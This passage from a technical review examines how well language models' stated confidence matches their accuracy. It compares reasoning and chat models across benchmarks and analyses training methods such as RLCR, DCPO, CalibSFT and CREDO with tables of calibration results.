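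Comparisons of released models do not isolate sharpening, because the models also differ in their training examples, supervised training and reasoning length. One pair in the table comes closer: R1-Distill-Qwen, which learned to reason by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and OR1-Preview, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On the same assumption, both had an average stated confidence of 69% on NonambigQA. OR1-Preview had slightly higher ECE and AUROC on both factual sets. Most of the difference from Qwen2.5-Instruct was therefore present before this last round of RLVR, which hardly changed the stated confidence. This is only one pair, tested on questions unlike those in the training.

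Yoon and colleagues also gave three non-reasoning models, without changing their weights, three examples of the long, self-questioning chains that reasoning models write. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The other two models improved less, from 0.135 to 0.091 and from 0.118 to 0.096. At least part of the reasoning models' calibration advantage therefore comes from what a model writes before it states its confidence, not from a change in how concentrated its answer distribution is.

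Reasoning models also did better on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The two groups' guesses were about equally good, so almost all of the difference came from the stated chances. DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base model. But LifeEval favours reasoning models, because a model that has learned roughly how long people live can calculate the chance it should state. Models can't make such a calculation for most questions about whether an answer is right.

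### More reasoning on the same question

Yoon and colleagues tested whether longer chains of reasoning make stated confidence better calibrated. They cut chains off at every 10% of their length, from 0% to 100%, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. Accuracy on the factual questions they used changed little as the chains got longer, but the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily on nearly every measure. The non-reasoning models showed no consistent trend, and some got worse.

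They then edited the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen to find out which parts mattered.

| Chain | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the explicit assessment of confidence from the reasoning chain made little difference, but removing the alternatives and changes of direction eliminated almost all of the benefit of reasoning without changing accuracy. The edited chain contained only steps that supported the final answer, so the model was judging a one-sided argument. Stated confidence seems to depend heavily on whether the chain contains reasons for doubt.

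Longer reasoning alone did not reliably improve calibration when Yoon and colleagues made models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of a finished chain.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions and found that the models typically stated confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers. They then ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They write in the abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average over all questions. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%, but on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose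 by considerably more.

On questions that a model missed at every level of effort, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals average stated confidence. That confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Mei and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought.

That may be so, but even a calibrated model can show such a rise if we look only at questions it got wrong. Suppose that with little reasoning a model states 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. With more reasoning, it corrects 30 of its 40 mistakes, keeps all its right answers, and states 90% on each question. It is calibrated both times, yet its confidence on the 10 questions it missed both times rose from 60% to 90%. The SimpleQA result is better evidence that deeper reasoning does harm, because it covers every question in the set.

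Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They gave the model 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and had it predict whether the scientists had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. A second set came from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer.

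| | Climate statements | Cancer classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no reasoning | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Accuracy with the largest budget | 41.7% | 62.2% |
| Overestimate of experts' confidence, no reasoning | 6% | 15.6% |
| Overestimate with a few hundred tokens | 21.3% | 35.6% |

On the climate statements, accuracy rose to 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and recovered only at very large budgets. The rise was 10 statements out of 300, which could be chance.

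These results measure how well a model judges scientists' confidence in a claim, not how confident it is in its own answers. A model could overestimate the scientists' confidence and still correctly estimate that less than half of its guesses are right, but Lacombe and colleagues never asked it how sure it was of a guess. Their finding that search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% also needs care, because a search could presumably find the original sentence with its label attached.

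Newer models show a mixed pattern too. Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions and 400 logic puzzles. The table compares the confidence the models stated before and after solving a problem.

| Model and questions | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
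| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

Solving the problem before stating confidence helped on mathematics but made little difference to ECE on trivia. On logic puzzles, it helped GPT-5.4 considerably but made Claude's results worse. On mathematics, Claude's confidence before solving was no better than chance at predicting which answers would be right, but its confidence afterwards predicted this well. Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, so neither model could reason at length. The limit may also have cut off some solutions, which would have lowered accuracy and made the models look more overconfident.

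The findings of Yoon and colleagues and of Mei and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yoon and colleagues compared the calibration of reasoning models with that of non-reasoning models, while Mei and colleagues measured it against perfect calibration. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be overconfident. Yoon and colleagues also found that reasoning models rarely state confidence below 55%.

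The two groups also compared different ranges of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found an improvement between no reasoning and the model's natural stopping point, whereas even Mei and colleagues' low-effort setting included some reasoning. After some initial reasoning, more seems to help when it lets the model correct mistakes, as on GPQA. When the model lacks a fact, further reasoning can't supply it and may only add arguments for the answer already chosen. This explanation fits SimpleQA but is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have varied the effort and the content of the reasoning separately on the same questions.

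Calibration also depends on what the model looks for when it rereads its reasoning. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. Average ECE rose slightly when the request was neutral but fell, mainly on SimpleQA, when the copy was asked to find flaws. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its replies that stated a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

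### Hard questions and Humanity's Last Exam

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis and tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including LifeEval. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on difficult logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

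LifeEval shows the same pattern, and it sets difficulty by how many years off an answer may be, not by which questions the models get wrong. With a margin of one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being right when the actual chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the actual chance was 92.0%. The actual chance rose by 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 46. Any model whose confidence changes too little with difficulty will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people often are.

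The reasoning models adjusted their stated confidence to difficulty much better than the chat models did. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew as the questions became harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as much as it should and 1 means, roughly, that it doesn't change at all. The average was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, scored 0.996 and stated about 80% confidence however hard the questions were.

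Stated confidence is also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar facts. When Kale translated the trivia questions into Marathi, an Indian language, the ECE of GPT-5.4's confidence before answering hardly changed (0.195 in English and 0.205 in Marathi). On 201 questions about local events that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports, it was 0.421. Claude's ECE was 0.071 on the English trivia and 0.378 on the local questions. Confidence stated after answering was better calibrated on the local questions but still poor, with an ECE of 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude. These questions differed from the trivia in more than their subject, so local knowledge may not account for the whole increase.

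*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of stated confidence on hard questions. Subject experts wrote the questions, and the organisers accepted one for human review only if several leading models of the time had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 went on to review, and the final exam has 2,500 questions. When it first appeared, models got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80%.

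For the models used in the screening, these errors result partly from how the questions were selected. Newer models weren't used to choose the questions, so their results are fairer, although they may share some of the older models' mistakes. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page shows how much results have changed since the exam first appeared. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists several models on it. The calibration error here is a root mean square, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. The last column shows roughly what the error would be if the model had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

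| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second-highest accuracy | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the second-ranked model had almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors were 51 and 20. Gemini's error is close to that of a model that is always certain, while the second-ranked model must have stated much lower confidence on many of its wrong answers. A model can therefore have low accuracy on hard questions without being badly calibrated. Some of the remaining error may come from mistakes in the exam, which its organisers are still correcting.

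A low calibration error also doesn't show that a model makes few mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

*ConfidenceBench* also found that more accurate models are not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of its 15 models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for choosing among four options at random and always stating 25% confidence.

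### Stated confidence and answer frequency in the same model

To find out how sharpening affects a model's stated confidence, researchers would need to measure that confidence and the model's answer frequencies before and after RLVR. Existing studies make only part of this comparison. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among samples, but only in small models without reasoning training. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compares both measures in reasoning models, but its AUROC figures don't measure calibration.

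Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability in GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two measures had similar expected calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. Token probabilities tended to be higher. They warn that the comparison is unreliable because the models reasoned before answering, which distorts the answer token's probability.

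No published study appears to track both answer frequency and stated confidence during RLVR. If answer frequency rose while accuracy and stated confidence stayed the same, sharpening would have increased overconfidence as measured by answer frequency, but not as measured by stated confidence. If stated confidence also rose, the next step would be to check whether the reasoning chains had lost the alternatives and expressions of doubt that had kept it lower.

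## Whether calibration can be restored while answers stay concentrated

In principle, a model's stated confidence can be calibrated however concentrated its answers are. If this works in practice, methods that correct stated confidence should reduce calibration error without changing accuracy or answer concentration.

Most recent methods train a separate report of confidence, so even if they succeeded completely, answer frequencies would remain as overconfident as before. Calibration with Semantic Reward works on answer frequencies directly.

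### A penalty for misstated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual reward. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 for a right answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

They call this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The table shows what it pays.

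| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average if right 90% of the time | Average if right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

In both of the last two columns, stating the true probability earns more. If an answer is right with probability *p* and the model states *p*, it earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

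The Brier score works here because it is bounded. Under the log score, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, labelled 60%, would score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, labelled 0%, would score 0, so the reward would favour the wrong answer.

RLCR's reward does not encourage the model to spread out its answers. Suppose A is right on 60 questions in 100 and B is right on the other 40. If stated confidence matches accuracy, answering A earns an average of 0.36 and answering B earns 0.16. The difference is 0.20, the same as under RLVR, which pays 0.60 and 0.40. With two possible answers, the differences always match because *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that A is right. Once the model's confidence is calibrated, RLCR therefore gives it the same incentive as RLVR to always answer A.

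Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. One set of runs used HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary passages removed, and the other used mathematics problems. They tested each model on questions like its training data and on five or six other datasets.

| Training set and method | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
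|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLVR with separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
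| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

For the RLVR models, accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 or slightly more in every test, so the models must have stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. The researchers got these figures by adding a sentence to the end of each response, and the wording of that sentence may partly explain why the figures were so high.

The classifier rows are the cleanest test of whether calibration can be restored without changing the answers. The classifier is a second model trained with log loss to predict whether the RLVR model's answer is right. The RLVR model doesn't change, so its accuracy and answer distribution stay the same. With the classifier's predictions as the confidence scores, ECE on HotpotQA falls from 0.37 to 0.07. The questions and responses therefore contained enough information for calibrated confidence, but the RLVR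 model's stated confidence didn't reflect it.

RLCR achieves a similar correction within one model, mostly because of its reward rather than its uncertainty analysis. On HotpotQA, asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while asking the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE to 0.09.

RLCR was still far from calibrated on other datasets, with an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25, about half that of RLVR. Its stated confidences were also inconsistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's total stayed near 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets.

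These tests used one response per question at temperature 0, so they can't show how concentrated the answers were. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* reports how varied the answers were when single-answer versions of RLVR and RLCR, trained from Qwen3-8B, were sampled several times. On HotpotQA questions with missing passages, the diversity score was 0.59 for RLVR and 0.62 for RLCR. On medical diagnosis, it was 0.62 for RLVR and 0.50 for RLCR. RLCR's answers were about as concentrated as RLVR's on the first task and more concentrated on the second. These models come from different training runs than those in the table, so the evidence on calibration and the evidence on concentration come from different models.

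### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that adding a calibration term to the reward must cost accuracy, because the two objectives pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. They give each response *y* a fixed confidence φ(*y*) and define the model's confidence *C* on a question as the average of φ over its responses. Let *R* be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let ℓ be the calibration loss, which compares *C* with the model's accuracy. The inner product of the two gradients is then

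$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{accuracy}},\nabla J_{\text{calibration}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi).$$

The product uses the Fisher metric, which measures changes in the model's output distribution rather than its weights. If the model is overconfident, ∂ℓ/∂*C* is positive. If its right responses to the question also have higher confidence than its wrong ones, the covariance is positive too. The product is then negative, so a small step that improves one objective harms the other. In this account, the calibration update lowers average confidence by making high-confidence responses rarer, which are more often right.

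The argument holds accuracy fixed as the target while the update changes it. Suppose half of the responses are right and carry a confidence of 0.9, while the wrong ones carry 0.7. Average confidence is 0.80 and the gap is 0.30. Moving ten points of probability from right responses to wrong ones lowers confidence to 0.78, but it also lowers accuracy to 0.40, so the gap widens to 0.38. Moving ten points the other way narrows the gap to 0.22. If the loss is the squared gap and the target moves with the model, the product becomes

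$$2(C-A)\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)\bigr),$$

where *A* is accuracy. This is never negative for an overconfident model, because φ lies between 0 and 1.

The proposition also doesn't apply to RLCR's reward, which compares each response's confidence with its own result. In the example, RLCR subtracts 0.01 from the reward for a correct response and 0.49 from the reward for an incorrect one, so its calibration term favours correct responses.

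RLCR's measured effect on accuracy varies across studies. Compared with plain RLVR, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 0.2 points in the experiments by Damani and colleagues and by an average of 3.9 points in those by Ma and colleagues. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found losses of 2.4 points on mathematics and 2.8 on code. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a gain of 1.2 points on mathematics. If the objectives alone put accuracy and calibration in conflict, the results should be more consistent.

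Ma and colleagues respond to the conflict with Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which rewards two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens get the ordinary reward for correctness, while the tokens that state the model's confidence get a reward that shrinks as that confidence gets further from a target. The target combines the response's own correctness with the accuracy of its group, because group accuracy is a less noisy estimate of how often the model solves the problem.

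Suppose six of eight responses are right and the target gives equal weight to a response's own correctness and the group's accuracy. The target is then 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. DCPO penalizes the absolute distance between stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that can't distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones therefore does best by always stating 0.875, which is 12.5 points too high. With group accuracy as the only target, it would state 0.75. In practice, however, the mixed target gave a lower average ECE (0.128 against 0.209), perhaps because it also teaches the model to distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

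The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B, with stated confidence as the measure.

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The fall from 0.435 to 0.128 is between the untrained model and DCPO, and GRPO alone accounts for 0.063 of it. DCPO's accuracy matches the 60.4% that GRPO reached in tests that used token probabilities instead of a stated confidence. Asking GRPO to state a confidence seems to lower its accuracy by three percentage points, which would also explain most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy in this experiment.

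DCPO separates the tokens that each reward affects, but the same weights still produce the answer and the confidence. If accuracy and calibration conflicted inherently, separating the tokens shouldn't have helped. The last row of the table suggests that the harm comes from applying one reward to every token in the response. This harm may depend on the training setup, since RLCR and DCPO had nearly equal accuracy on mathematics in *On the Pitfalls* (65.3% and 64.7%).

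DCPO's calibration gain is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan and colleagues ran DCPO on mathematics with three random seeds, its average ECE was 0.217, slightly worse than GRPO's 0.199. None of these experiments measured answer concentration, and DCPO gives the answer tokens the plain right-or-wrong reward, so there is no reason to expect its answers to be less concentrated than GRPO's.

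### When a model almost never states doubt

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model outputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three open models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to math problems, and that high values dominated even among wrong answers.

If a model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values, the gradient that raises or lowers value *i* is

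$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating that value, $u_i$ is its expected reward and *J* is the average reward. Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.3, and the model states 0.9 in 99% of responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. Under the Brier penalty, the gradient towards 0.3 is about 0.0036. If the model stated the two values equally often, it would be 0.09, or 25 times as large. In 92% of groups of eight responses, the value 0.3 wouldn't appear at all.

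In these conditions, a model can lower its ECE by adjusting the few confidence values it usually gives, without learning which answers are less likely to be correct. During training with RLCR, DCPO and a third method, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. After RLCR, accuracy on the Minerva mathematics problems was 39.1 points lower than on MATH500, while average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

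The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It draws 50 responses to each problem and sets each response's confidence target halfway between the problem's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a problem that the model solves 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.30, so the average across all responses is 0.60. Since 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of responses for every target value. The model learns confidence from all of these responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

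The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics, averaged over eight mathematics sets and eight sets of general questions.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | General questions: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.3%, 0.344, 0.719 | 45.4%, 0.469, 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2%, 0.315, 0.732 | 43.9%, 0.515, 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5%, 0.142, 0.799 | 46.4%, 0.255, 0.612 |
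| RLCR | 65.3%, 0.145, 0.824 | 44.0%, 0.312, 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2%, 0.086, 0.863 | 45.7%, 0.182, 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7%, 0.122, 0.782 | 44.0%, 0.324, 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8%, 0.104, 0.851 | 44.8%, 0.173, 0.728 |

Plain RLVR slightly improved the calibration of stated confidence on mathematics and worsened it on general questions, as it had on the other datasets Damani and colleagues tested. RLCR and DCPO corrected much of the error, but their ECE on general questions was still more than twice as high as on mathematics. Starting from CalibSFT reduced ECE in both domains, but CalibSFT combined with RLCR still had an ECE of 0.309 on one set of factual questions, which the model answered correctly only 24% of the time.

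CalibSFT alone can make a model underconfident. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, it raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306, even though the model answered 94.6% correctly. RLCR then lowered ECE to 0.028, so the two stages correct different mistakes.

CalibSFT spreads out the model's confidence reports, not its answers. On mathematics, the effective number of confidence values (the exponential of their entropy) rose from 6.9 with RLCR alone to 49.4 with CalibSFT added. The experiments' self-consistency score averages the stated confidence of the responses that reach the most common answer, so it doesn't test whether answer frequencies are calibrated. Majority voting gives one indirect sign that the answers varied about as much as before. On mathematics, a majority vote was 5.5 points more accurate than a single response with RLCR alone, and 5.1 points more accurate with CalibSFT added.

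### Confidence that the model doesn't have to sample

Fan and colleagues avoid the exploration problem with a method called CREDO, in which the model no longer writes a number. They reserve two tokens, H for high and L for low. After the answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, they compute

$$c=\frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}.$$

CREDO uses the probability of a token other than the answer token. This resembles the Yes-or-No probability that Xie and colleagues trained with supervised learning, but CREDO trains it during reinforcement learning.

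Because *c* is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can move it directly towards a target by reducing the squared error. A model that gives 0.9 can learn to give 0.3 without ever having sampled 0.3. Computing *c* instead of sampling it also removes the random error that sampling adds. If the target is 0.7 and a model states 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average is correct but its squared error is still 0.04.

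The target again mixes a response's correctness with its group's accuracy, which makes the best value of *c* less sensitive to the individual response. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time, but the content of one response suggests a 0.9 probability that it is correct. With the mixture and group size used in the experiments, the best value for that response is 0.77. The best values still average 0.60 over all responses to the problem.

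CREDO also changes how the model learns to answer, by giving more weight to responses whose result differs most from the predicted confidence. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of correcting confidence, though two variants of the experiment come closer. The table gives results on mathematics for Qwen3-8B, with one random seed.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stated confidence | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
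| RLCR, stated confidence | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| Two-token confidence, trained only through the reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence output | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

In the fourth row, the reward for answers depends only on correctness, and a separate output learns to predict whether each response is right. This model had nearly the same ECE as CREDO. A model trained with the ordinary reward can therefore give well-calibrated confidence, at least in its own domain, if it learns its confidence from a signal other than that reward. The third row shows that the two tokens don't improve calibration by themselves. CREDO's higher accuracy came largely from the extra weight on surprising results, since removing that weight lowered accuracy to 72.1%.

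The continuous score also lets users choose a confidence threshold more precisely. On mathematics, CREDO gives them 372 possible thresholds, while RLCR gives 15 and DCPO gives 22 because those models output the same few confidence values repeatedly.

CREDO stayed better calibrated than the alternatives outside its training domain. In models trained on code and tested on mathematics, ECE was 0.117 for CREDO, 0.170 for RLCR, 0.205 for DCPO and 0.335 for GRPO. The researchers measured accuracy and confidence but not agreement among samples, so CREDO's effect on answer frequencies is unknown.

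### Several answers in one response

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains the model to list several distinct answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of listed answers that are right, minus the average Brier penalty over the list. For the 100 questions that a model can't tell apart, the ideal response lists A at 60% and B at 40%, whereas under RLVR or RLCR the model would stop giving B.

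The table compares single-answer RLCR, sampled several times to make a set, with the multi-answer version.

| Task | Right answers per set | Accuracy of one chosen answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA with missing passages | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 1,782 → 622 |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 518 → 251 |

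Listing several answers produced more correct ones on all three tasks and used fewer tokens. But on medical diagnosis, the first answer listed was correct less often than a single-answer model's response. The main comparisons use the same kinds of task as training, so they don't show whether the benefits carry over to other domains.

This method reduces concentration within a response but not necessarily between responses. A model could write the same list with the same percentages every time, and the first answer would then have an answer frequency of 1. The diversity score for multi-answer models counts distinct answers within a list, and part of the reward requires them to be distinct. The near-perfect scores on the two question-answering tasks therefore don't measure whether answers vary across repeated runs.

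*Reaching Beyond the Mode* reports better calibration for whole sets of answers, but this is also a weaker property than it may seem. When only one answer can be right, the set's confidence is the sum of the individual confidences, and the test compares this sum with how often the set contains the right answer. If either A or B is always right, a model that gives A 40% and B 60% would pass perfectly, even if both confidences were off by 20 points.
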